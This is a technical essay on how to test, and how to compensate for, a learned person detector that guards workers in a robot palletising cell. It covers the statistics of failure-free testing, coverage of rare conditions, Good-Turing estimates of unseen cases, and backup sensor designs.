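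| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Missed entries per hour with nine frames | Frames needed for level b | Time at ten frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.252 (independent) | 0.00008 | 11 | 1.1 s |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 | 2 s |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 126 | 12.6 s |

With a value of 0.9, the arm could be moving beside an undetected worker for more than 12 seconds.

This model is still too optimistic if $\lambda$ differs between people. A miss rate of 0.252 could mean that the detector misses everybody in a quarter of the frames, or that it misses a quarter of the people in every frame. Combining frames works very well in the first case and achieves nothing in the second. A test that only counts missed people across all frames gives the same result for both.

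A much smaller group is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose one entry in 1,000 involves a person the detector never finds, perhaps a cleaner in a hooded coverall facing away from the cameras. The cell would then miss at least 0.02 entries an hour, or one every 50 hours, however many frames it combined. That rate is 2,000 times the limit for level b.

### The rule of three

The team can avoid these assumptions about frames by testing the whole safety function. In each trial, a person enters and the arm either stops in time or does not. Then only the entries have to be independent.

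If the true probability of a miss is $p$, the probability of seeing no misses in $n$ independent entries is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=3/n$ this is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, so a detector with a miss rate of $3/n$ or more would complete the test without a miss at most one time in 20. This is an instance of the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure probability when $n$ independent trials produce no failures.

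The same rule works for hours. To show fewer than 0.00001 failures an hour, the limit for level b, the cell would have to run without a failure for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation. At 20 entries an hour, that is 6 million entries. Level d would require 60 million. A test with 2,000 entries would already be a large project, and even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.15% per entry. That is 0.03 missed entries an hour, 3,000 times the limit for level b.

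A single miss makes the test much longer.

| Misses during the test | Hours needed for level b | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 474,000 | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 630,000 | 12.6 million |

A good detector can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate one-tenth of the limit would still have about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 300,000 hours.

### Ways to shorten the test

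In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined how far statistical testing can go. They modelled software as a process that receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with a constant probability $p$. The probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is then

$$P(t)=1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

They calculated the expected test time for a flight system whose probability of failure in ten hours must be no more than $10^{-9}$. It was more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

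The palletising cell is an easier case. Butler and Finelli call rates below $10^{-7}$ an hour "ultrareliability" and rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ "moderate", so levels b and d are both moderate. Their conclusion that testing is infeasible applies to the ultrareliable class. A long test for level b is possible in principle, but it may cost too much.

Accelerated testing can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. In Butler and Finelli's example, testing at 0.1 seconds per input would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one a month. The palletising cell is also slow, with 20 entries an hour, but each test requires a person to walk in, and replaying old recordings adds no new entries. Even if volunteers entered every 20 seconds around the clock, 6 million entries would take nearly four years.

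A supplier could instead collect hours from 50 cells in parallel, with other safeguards protecting the workers. Each cell would need 6,000 hours, or about eight months. However, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. Hours from 49 brightly lit warehouses provide little evidence about reliability in a dim one. They also warn that a repair can introduce new faults, and that only another long period without failures seems able to establish confidence in it. A cautious team would therefore restart the count of hours after every retraining.

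Simulated tests could supply millions of entries cheaply. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method for judging whether each answer was right. For a camera system, the team would also have to show that the rendered people are as hard to detect as real ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the claim and the confidence the assessor wants.

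*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Using earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use anything the team knew before the test. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and update it with the test results. In principle, strong earlier evidence can replace some of the testing.

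Littlewood and Strigini used this approach in 1993 and were not encouraged. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system runs for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%.

A prior can help more if it represents real experience. If the prior is an exponential distribution, which is one convenient choice, earlier evidence counts as a number of failure-free hours that the team can add to its own. If that evidence were equivalent to 250,000 hours, another 50,000 would support 95% confidence in level b, but the team would have to justify the 250,000. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only 1,000, essentially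 has to believe that from the start.

A good record with similar products is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects, and the observer had no opinion of the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes this is 86%, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the new detector is not good enough. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

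A newer approach, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the most pessimistic result. Suppose an assessor is $\theta$ confident that the miss probability is no higher than a goal $\epsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a less strict limit $b$. In the worst case, the detector either just meets the goal or just fails the limit. After $n$ entries without a miss, the confidence is at least

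$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For the palletising cell, $b$ is one in two million. With a goal ten times stricter and a prior confidence of 75%, the assessor needs about 4.1 million entries to reach 95% confidence. With a prior confidence of 90%, 1.7 million are enough. But 1.7 million entries still take 83,000 hours, and it is hard to justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of one in 20 million before the test.

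Salako and Zhao extended this method to assessors who doubt that the tests are independent. Surprisingly, if the assessor gives some weight to the possibility that outcomes tend to repeat, a long run of successes first raises the assessor's confidence and then lowers it. The successes could mean that the system is very reliable, that the tests are all easy, or that the people checking the results are overlooking failures. As the run grows, easy tests become a better explanation than a low but real failure rate.

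The palletising team could easily produce such a run. If ten colleagues entered the cell 100,000 times each in the same vests, a perfect score would mostly show that the detector recognises those ten people. Salako and Zhao find that confidence need not fall in this way if the system may be completely free of faults, as a very simple reactor protection system might be. They do not expect automated driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning, to be fault-free, and the same applies to a learned person detector. They also find cases where a few isolated failures would make the assessor more confident than none would, because failures separated by successes are evidence that the outcomes do not simply repeat.

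How much such doubts matter depends on the case. Salako and Zhao warn in their earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The assessor should expect correlation from the start if a detector has known systematic errors.

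### Results by slice

A test that cannot confirm a miss rate of one in two million can still find conditions in which the detector is clearly inadequate, if the team reports each condition separately. The table shows results from an invented test of the whole safety function in the palletising cell, with upper bounds at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Expected share of entries | Test entries | Missed entries | Upper bound on miss rate | Missed entries per 1,000 hours, at the measured rate |
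|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 80% | 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% | 0 |
| Upright, poor light | 14% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0 |
| Crouching, good light | 5% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | 2 |
| Crouching, poor light | 1% | 500 | 10 | 3.4% | 4 |

The detector's average miss rate, weighted by the expected shares, is 0.03% of entries, but two thirds of the expected misses come from 1% of the entries. The average is also a poor measure of the risk to any one person. A technician who clears jams on the night shift repeatedly crouches in poor light, and the detector misses one in 50 such entries.

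Separate results also show where combining frames will fail. If the detector misses upright people in 2% of frames, mostly because of noise, combining a few more frames will help. If it misses one posture in 90% of frames, the team needs better data, another sensor or a different way of protecting people in that posture.

The number of test entries must appear beside every rate. Finding no misses among 20 people lying on the floor gives an upper bound of about 14% on the miss rate, while finding none among 2,000 upright people gives an upper bound of 0.15%. Even separate results for each condition give no estimate for untested conditions.

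### Why mean average precision can hide dangerous misses

Developers usually summarise a detector's performance by its mean average precision (mAP), the mean of its average precision over all object classes. Kurzidem and colleagues call this measure unsuitable for safety because it obscures the errors that matter, and suggest looking at the absolute numbers of misses and false alarms.

Part of the problem is that mAP averages over classes. Suppose retraining lowers the palletising detector's average precision for people from 0.90 to 0.86 but raises it for AGVs from 0.80 to 0.96. The mAP rises from 0.85 to 0.91, although the detector has become worse at detecting people, the task on which safety depends. Average precision for people alone is a better measure, but it still combines results over many thresholds, while the cell runs at only one. It also gives every labelled person the same weight,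 so a rare posture hardly affects it, as the experiment with lying people showed.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured how much a summary score can mislead. They trained four designs of pedestrian detector eleven times each and compared two scores, both of which are better when lower. The first is the log-average miss rate, which is the usual score in this field, rather than mAP, and averages the miss rates at nine levels of false alarms. The second is a version that counts only clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 kilometres an hour. It also ignores false alarms close to real pedestrians, since these disturb a car less.

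| Design | Usual score | Score for nearby people |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

When the designs were ranked on nearby people instead of by the usual score, the second-placed and last-placed designs swapped places. Some of the differences are within the variation between training runs, so the exact order is uncertain. The usual score is a poor guide here because it mostly reflects performance on distant pedestrians. The test images contain 1,269 clearly visible people in the background and only 348 in the foreground.

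Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed the fewest nearby people. That threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design, so a team has to set it for each trained detector. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed someone nearby at the lowest threshold tested. The other 37 missed nobody, but by the rule of three, a detector that misses none of 348 people could still have a miss rate of almost 0.9%.

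For the palletising cell, mAP can still be a convenient way to compare early versions. But the evidence for the safety function should be the count of missed entries at the threshold the cell will use, along with the number of trials in each slice.

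## Why no dataset can cover every condition

However carefully the palletising team records and tests, its data will miss some conditions. The attributes have too many combinations to record, the list of attributes is incomplete, many conditions are too rare to appear during recording, and the workplace changes afterwards. Recording for longer helps with some of these limits much more than with others.

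### Too many combinations

The cell's twelve attributes, with four values each, allow $4^{12}=16{,}777{,}216$ combinations. One second of video for each would make 194 days of continuous footage. If the team waited for natural entries, and every entry showed a new combination, it would need 96 years at 20 entries an hour. (All figures for the cell are illustrative.) Excluding impossible combinations helps only a little. If nine in ten were impossible, about 1.7 million would remain, and adding one more attribute with four values would quadruple that number.

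The usual argument against needing every combination of conditions is that most faults depend on only a few attributes together, but the evidence for this comes from software and may not apply to neural networks. If no fault involved more than three attributes, the data would only have to include every triple of values, 14,080 in all. Each image covers 220 triples, so about 600 combinations picked at random would probably miss no more than one or two. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* cites earlier evidence that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all software failures. This makes sense for ordinary programs, where a fault often appears only under a condition such as "if the order is foreign and the payment is late", and programmers rarely write conditions with many parts. A neural network has no such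 written conditions.

Tests on neural networks give mixed results. *TestifAI* tested image and text classifiers on inputs with one or two changes at a time, such as blur and contrast. The results were used to train a small model to predict the classifiers' accuracy under three or four changes at once. The model's aggregate error was under 7%, which supports the view that tests of one or two changes can predict average accuracy under larger combinations.

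The results are worse when inputs are examined individually. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about images, altering each image in 20 ways and the wording of each question in 20 ways, then trying all 400 combinations. For two of the models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed with each change applied alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed. About 90% of the failures recurred when the tests were repeated, so chance explains few of them.

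Wan and Wang also tried sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of values among four factors, namely the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. For the same two models, these sets found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Whether this refutes the reply depends on whether one counts changes or values. Each failure needed only two changes, but many also needed particular strengths, which makes them combinations of four values. Similarly, the palletising team might record "light dust" together with "crouching" but still lack the density of dust and the depth of crouch at which the detector fails.

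Neither study tested person detectors. Together they suggest that covering pairs and triples works well for estimating average performance but does not reliably find every input on which a detector fails. A function that is allowed to miss only one entry in two million needs a reliable way to find those inputs.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Suppose the team could record all 16.8 million combinations. The coverage score would be 100% even if every person in the images faced the nearest camera, because the direction a person faces is not one of the twelve attributes.

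Neglecting one attribute of the data can also leave a gap in another. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system for vehicles that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently nobody had trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear such clothing. The developers might have found the omission by reviewing the weather and locations in the data, but that review would not have shown that the detector would have trouble with bright yellow.

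Some conditions that matter are relations between items already on the list. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but a car should wait for the pedestrian to cross and then go, whereas it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. In the palletising cell, a worker might lean over an AGV to free a stuck pallet. The worker and the AGV then form a single outline, although the arm has to stop for the worker and ignore the AGV. If coverage were measured by counting pairs, this scene would still count as covered, because the ODD lists both bending people and loaded AGVs.

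Using an established list does not solve the problem, because the list was made for another purpose. Yildiz and colleagues measure the coverage of driving data against 95 types of conflict from a study of human drivers. Most of these types describe how vehicles move, such as head-on or off the side of the road. A dataset could therefore contain all 95 and still have no pedestrians in reflective clothing.

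### Many rare conditions

A condition that occurs once in ten million entries will almost certainly be missing from the data. One such condition hardly matters on its own, but thousands of them together can matter a lot. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its rare values make up a substantial share of the total.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car meets 100 kinds of surprise. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers would fix them all. The second car meets 100,000 kinds. The same billion miles would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

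The table applies this to the palletising cell. In both cases, one entry in 1,000 involves a condition in which the detector misses people, and the team fixes the detector perfectly for each kind of condition after seeing it once.

| | 10 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 entries | 1 in 10 million entries |
| Kinds seen in 100,000 entries (seven months) | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
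| Expected misses after those repairs | 1 in 22 million entries | 1 in 1,010 entries |
| Recording time needed to reach level b | About five months | About 430 years |

A team cannot tell at the start which column it is in, because both detectors miss one person in 1,000 entries.

Assuming that every repair works perfectly is optimistic. Koopman's later article cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that when one network handles everything from sensing to driving, it is hard to identify the training data that would correct an unwanted behavior.

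Repairs can also achieve more than the table allows. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post, says that generalising from recorded data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. If the 10,000 kinds in the cell fell into ten classes, and staged examples of a few kinds repaired the whole class, the team would be back in the left-hand column. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many kinds each repair covers as well as on how many kinds there are.

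Koopman's slide had a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and he still says only that the tail "might be" too heavy for road vehicles. An indoor cell probably has a lighter tail of rare conditions than a road, because it has fixed cameras, a known staff and a limited range of goods. Published measurements of this tail in industrial cells seem hard to find.

### A workplace that changes

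A common condition can be missing from a dataset because it began after recording ended. A new uniform, for example, can appear in almost every entry into the cell from the day it is introduced. The data may have covered the cell well when recording ended, and recording for longer beforehand would not have captured the uniform.

Planned changes are the easiest to deal with. A fifth kind of clothing would add about 4.2 million combinations to the cell, but only 44 pairs. Since a plant orders uniforms weeks in advance, the team can stage those pairs with a few samples before anybody wears the uniform to work. The team also has some warning of a new product or a moved conveyor.

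Other changes happen without notice. A supplier switches to a shinier film, an agency sends temporary workers in their own jackets, or the lamps slowly grow dimmer. The season can also change what people wear, and Koopman's examples of common things that training data may lack include heavy parkas in summer and shorts in winter. A change may affect only how often each condition occurs. If the plant added a night shift, more people would crouch in poor light. The dataset would remain complete, but any average based on the old proportions would be wrong.

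Old recordings can also inflate the coverage score. For example, images of people in a discontinued uniform still count towards the minimum for the posture or lighting they show.

### Estimating how much is unseen

A team can't list the conditions it has never met, but it can estimate how often it will meet one. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back, and asking about the colours that have hardly appeared. The classic answer is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. The probability that the next draw shows a new colour is roughly

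$$\hat M_0=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of draws and $f_1$ is the number of colours that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose the palletising team logs 5,000 entries at 20 an hour, which takes a little over ten days, and sorts them into types of condition. Forty types occur only once. Dividing 40 by 5,000 gives an estimate that about 0.8% of further entries will be of a type the team has not seen, or about one every six hours.

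The reason for counting types that occurred once is easy to see if one removes a single entry from the log and treats it as the next arrival. It would be new to the other 4,999 entries exactly when its type occurred only once. This is true of 40 of the 5,000 entries. In symbols, if type $x$ has probability $p_x$, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

while the expected share of unseen types after $n$ entries is the same sum with $n$ in the exponent. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but with 5,000 entries the difference is negligible.

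The uncertainty is not negligible. One upper bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the frequencies of the types, is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

For the cell at 95% confidence, the bound is 7.9%, or one new type every 38 minutes. It is so loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution and does not depend on how rarely new types have actually appeared.

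The estimate also rests on assumptions that a workplace can easily violate.

- **Independent entries.** If a visitor in a dark coat comes in three times in one afternoon, his type occurs three times and drops out of $f_1$, so the estimate is too low. Counting each person once per shift reduces the problem. *Forking* (2026) gives an idea of the size of such errors in text, where successive words are far from independent. Its Good-Turing estimates of how often a new continuation would follow a familiar pair or triple of text units mostly came out at 0.86 to 0.94 of the measured figure.
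- **Unchanged conditions.** The estimate describes further entries under the same conditions as the logged ones. It cannot anticipate next month's uniform.
- **A log of all entries.** If the learned detector itself triggers the log, the people it misses are absent from the count, and they are the ones that matter most. A door counter or a motion detector should trigger it instead.
- **Correct types.** An annotator who mislabels one entry can create a type that seems to have occurred once.

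The estimate depends mostly on how the team defines a type. If the team used full combinations of all twelve attributes, it would probably find thousands of types that occurred once, and the estimate could approach 100%. A count of forty is plausible only with a coarser definition, such as combinations of clothing, posture and lighting. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows that merging types can only lower the share of poorly covered conditions, so an estimate from a coarse or incomplete list is a lower bound for the true, finer set of conditions.

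Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples, in both movement data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions. They see this agreement as a sign that the pattern is general to machine learning in use. The agreement may instead reflect how finely they divided the data, since the hospital sample had only 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code. They also took each type's probability from its share of the sample, which gives unseen types a probability of zero, so the 95% is not a Good-Turing estimate. The useful lesson for the palletising team is to fix the definition of a type before counting.

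### Whether detectors generalise far enough

Detectors routinely find people in combinations of clothing, posture and light that no training image showed, as any useful model must. Exhaustive coverage is therefore arguably unnecessary, since a good model applies what it has learned to new conditions. Large pretrained models strengthen this argument because they have already found people in settings for which nobody trained them specifically.

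Koopman defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake by an automated vehicle, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. Under these definitions, we can't ask whether models sometimes fail in well-covered conditions or succeed in uncovered ones, and both happen. His distinction between two kinds of gap is more helpful. If a training set contains dry and wet roads, a damp road falls between them, while a frozen road falls far outside both. A model would probably handle the damp road better than the frozen one, though Koopman warns that the model might arbitrarily treat a damp road as fully dry or fully wet.

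How good generalisation has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into one part for well-supported conditions and another for the rest. For misses, the same split is

$$m=(1-B)\,m_s+B\,m_u$$

where $B$ is the share of entries of unseen types, $m_s$ is the miss rate in familiar conditions and $m_u$ is the miss rate in unseen ones. Take $B$ as 0.8% and suppose, generously, that the detector never misses anyone in a familiar condition. To meet level b, it may then miss no more than one in 16,000 people in conditions it has never encountered. If it missed one in ten of them, which would be impressive by the standards of the experiments with gloves and unusual poses, the cell would miss someone about every 62 hours. That is 1,600 times the limit.

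Evidence for the optimistic view would have to be about $m_u$, but a high score on an ordinary test set is mostly about $m_s$. More experiments that remove a condition from the training data could provide such evidence. In one experiment of this kind, Kramer and colleagues' detectors almost completely failed to find people lying down. A single posture doesn't settle the question, but supporters of the view would need good results from many such experiments, including some that remove conditions very unlike anything left in the data.

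The other source is time. The team could freeze the detector, keep logging entries with a separate sensor, and have a person review every entry of a new type. This can refute the optimistic view quickly. If the detector missed one in ten people in new conditions, it would have only a 0.5% chance of detecting 50 in a row. Confirming the view is much harder because, by the rule of three, showing a miss rate below one in 16,000 takes 48,000 entries of new types without a miss. Even if new types kept arriving about every six hours, collecting that many would take 300,000 hours, as long as testing the whole safety function directly.

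A pretrained model may do well in such tests because its earlier training images included the tested conditions. That would still be a good result for this cell, but weak evidence of how the model will handle the next unexpected condition.

Because detectors can generalise, a dataset does not need to include all 16.8 million combinations of conditions, and covering every pair of conditions can be enough to produce a useful detector. But the evidence for generalisation is currently far too weak to justify a safety function relying on the detector in conditions absent from its training data.

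### When to stop collecting

In Koopman's view, developers need to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, rather than all of them. No realistic amount of data will by itself bring the palletising detector to level b, so the team needs to know when recording more data has become less useful than other ways of protecting people.

The team can stop collecting data for the listed conditions when each has its minimum number of examples in the training, validation and test sets, and adding training examples no longer reduces misses on the validation data. It should stage rare conditions rather than wait for them to occur.

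The team should set a limit for conditions not yet seen before it looks at the data, for example that fewer than 0.1% of entries may be of a new type. The simplest check is to freeze the list of known types and log another 3,000 entries, which takes about six days. If none is of a new type, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the share of such entries is below the limit. If new types appear, the team adds them to the list and starts another round. At the current estimate of 0.8%, the first round would contain about 24 entries of new types, so the team should expect several rounds.

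Stopping whenever the figure happens to look good would spoil this check, because a team that looks often enough will eventually have a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that allows looking after every entry. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and repeatedly bets that the next entry will not be new. After each entry, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

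$$1+\lambda(u-z)$$

where $u$ is the limit, $z$ is 1 for a new type and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. As long as the true share of unseen types is at least $u$, the game does not favour the gambler, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 coins is at most 5%. When it does reach 20, the team can stop.

With the largest bet, a limit of 0.1% and no new types, this happens after 2,998 entries, almost the same number as the rule of three gives. But a single new type would remove 99.9% of the wealth. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting points, which makes the method slower in the best case but much less sensitive to a new type in ordinary cases. They tested it on records of software-writing AI agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of sessions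 would bring an unseen kind of failure, and a limit of 0.1% would take far more.

Li and colleagues count only new kinds of failure, which can include any failure that existing fixes would not have prevented. This approach suits a robot cell well. If months of logging keep producing new types of clothing and cartons but the detector finds the person every time, the team is learning little from further recording. The team has reason to continue if the detector misses someone in a new way, even when new types of clothing and cartons have become rare.

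Any such rule has two limits. Li and colleagues note that their method does not account for how much harm a failure causes, and that sampling cannot bound the expected harm if a vanishingly rare event can do unlimited damage. A low estimate therefore does not justify skipping a dangerous condition that somebody has already thought of. The guarantee also holds only while the distribution of entries stays the same, so a new uniform, product or layout requires further data collection, at least for the pairs it affects.

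## Protecting people when the data fall short

When the palletising team stops collecting data, one in 1,000 entries into the cell may still be of a type the team has never recorded. At 20 entries an hour, that is one every 50 hours. (All figures for the cell are illustrative.) The cell's design has to protect the person entering even if the learned detector misses them.

### Conventional sensors as the safety layer

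The simplest way to protect people when the data fall short is to give the safety function to a sensor that does not have to recognise anything. A laser scanner could monitor the floor around the arm and stop the arm for any object, whether a worker or an AGV. The learned detector would then only help production. For example, it could detect an approaching AGV early enough for the arm to put down its carton and pause before the scanner forces an abrupt stop. If a planned pause takes 8 seconds and an abrupt stop takes 20, then with 15 AGV trips an hour the arm would lose two minutes of work instead of five.

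In this design, the detector's misses lead to lost time rather than injuries. If it misses 2% of the people who enter, the arm stops abruptly once every two and a half hours.

The arrangement works only if the learned detector cannot override the scanner. If the plant lets the detector cancel the scanner's stop whenever it classifies an object as an AGV, a worker misclassified as an AGV has no protection. The detector is then performing the safety function again, even if it is not documented as a safety function. Shrinking the scanner's zone is a less obvious form of the same mistake. If the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.3 metres in that time. A plant that allows less distance because the detector usually gives an earlier warning is relying on the detector to protect people.

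NVIDIA's *Build functional safety AI agents for industrial robots* describes a system that does rely on learned detection. Cameras in the building let robots run at full speed while no worker is in the monitored region, and safety functions start when a person enters. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected one such safety concept, for a forklift that loads trailers. This inspection provides less assurance than product certification would, and NVIDIA publishes no miss rate with the claim.

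Some robots need no detector because they limit their own force and stop on contact. Clara Vu, then chief technology officer of Veo Robotics, wrote in The Robot Report that this approach suits only smaller, slower and lighter robots, and that even these are hazardous when they carry something sharp. It would hardly suit an arm that swings heavy cartons at a useful speed.

### Treating the unknown as a person

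Veo built a system that does not try to recognise people but can still ignore some objects. In the patent *Ensuring safe operation of industrial machinery* (Vu, Denenberg and colleagues, 2022), the system divides the workspace into small cubes, for example 5 centimetres wide. Along each line of sight from a depth sensor, the cubes in front of the first object count as empty, those at its surface as occupied, and those behind it as unknown. Only space that a sensor has found to be empty can count as safe, and a stricter version requires two sensors to agree.

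The method has to be this cautious because many depth sensors rely on reflected infrared light. Dark jeans may reflect so little that the sensor receives no signal, just as it would from empty air. The system therefore treats a cube as empty only if the sensor detects something further along the same line, such as the floor. Legs in dark jeans hide the floor behind them, so the system marks the space they occupy as unknown instead of empty.

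Treating all unknown space as occupied would be safe, but Vu and colleagues admit that it may be "overly conservative". In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) at NIST similarly thought that a robot would be far less able to work with people if it shut down whenever something partly blocked a single sensor.

Vu and colleagues reduce these stops by checking whether a person could have reached the hidden space. Unknown space becomes "potentially occupied" if it borders an entrance or occupied space. The label then spreads through neighbouring unknown space at the speed of a moving person, and remains until a sensor shows the space is empty. At 1.6 metres per second, the label would cover a hidden strip 3 metres long in under two seconds.

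The system treats any detected object large enough to contain a person as a person, unless the object matches a stored model of a workpiece or came in where only workpieces enter, such as on a conveyor. In The Robot Report, Vu calls this "human until proven otherwise". The system could still mistake a person for a workpiece, so Vu goes too far in also saying that it "never has the chance to fail to recognize a human".

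In the palletising cell, the most likely mistake of this kind involves a worker leaning over an AGV to free a stuck pallet. A loose match with the AGV's model might count the worker as part of the vehicle, while a strict match would stop the arm whenever a carton stuck out. In the patent, a worker can also mark a new stack of boxes as safe, which is convenient but relies on that worker having checked behind the stack.

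With this method, the team needs far less data. It needs accurate models of AGVs, pallets and cartons, which the plant buys and can measure, instead of examples of every way a person can look. The drawback is a false stop whenever one of these objects looks unfamiliar or hides too much of the floor. If that happened on one AGV trip in five, the arm would stop three times an hour and lose one minute per hour, compared with five for a light curtain. If the plant changed its packaging every week, much of that advantage would disappear.

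Veo Robotics offered its product FreeMove with certification to performance level d, two levels above the target that Kurzidem and colleagues set for their learned detector. TÜV Rheinland certified it, according to Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove*. The certificate applies to the product, but the patent describes many variants that the product may not have used. In August 2024, the warehouse automation company Symbotic (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Veo's assets, including FreeMove.

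### Separate channels and shared blind spots

A cell that uses a learned person detector can add other channels in case the detector fails. Kurzidem and colleagues chose three ceiling cameras to handle occlusion and a conventional motion detector to handle unusual poses.

The cameras help much less with a gap in the training data than with occlusion. If the same detector analyses all three images and its training data lacked hooded coveralls, it may miss the cleaner in all three. Adding other kinds of sensor does not solve this if one learned program interprets all the signals. When Kramer and colleagues removed people lying down from the training data, the detectors with lidar and thermal cameras failed too.

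The unusual poses that the motion detector is meant to cover include lying on the floor, where it is weakest. Many motion detectors compare each frame with a background image that they keep updating, so that a newly placed pallet eventually stops counting as movement. If each frame contributes 1% to the background, the contrast between a motionless person and the background shrinks to

$$0.99^n$$

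of its original value after $n$ frames. At ten frames per second, it falls to a tenth in 23 seconds. By then, a worker who had collapsed beside the conveyor would be almost indistinguishable from the stored floor.

A worker entering the cell has to move, so the motion detector has a chance to stop the arm before the worker falls. The greater danger is that the arm restarts once the movement ends. The stop should hold until someone outside the cell has checked the whole floor and pressed a reset button. The team can test how well the system detects a motionless person by locking the arm, asking volunteers to lie still for five minutes in different places, and recording when each channel stops detecting them.

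Comparing depth measurements with those of the empty cell would be a better backup, because a person on the floor raises the measured surface whether or not they move. Vu and colleagues describe recording this background at start-up, when the system can safely assume that nobody is inside. But the background has to be updated when the pallets change, and a careless update could include a person on the floor.

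AGVs create another difficulty because they will also stop the arm if it stops for all movement. If the motion detector ignores anything the learned detector labels as an AGV, both detectors will miss a worker mislabelled as one. The cell could instead get AGV positions from the vehicles' own navigation systems, so that the two detectors would at least fail for different reasons.

Even channels that work differently can fail in the same conditions. The probability that both miss a person is

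$$P=\sum_c p_c\,a_c\,b_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of entries in condition $c$, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the two miss rates in that condition. This equals the product of the two average miss rates only if conditions that are harder for one channel are not, on the whole, harder for the other. Suppose both channels use the same colour cameras, and neither can find a person in dark clothes in very dim light.

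| Condition | Share of entries | Learned detector misses | Motion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes, very dim light | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All others | 99% | 1% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Average | | 2% | 5% | 1.04% |

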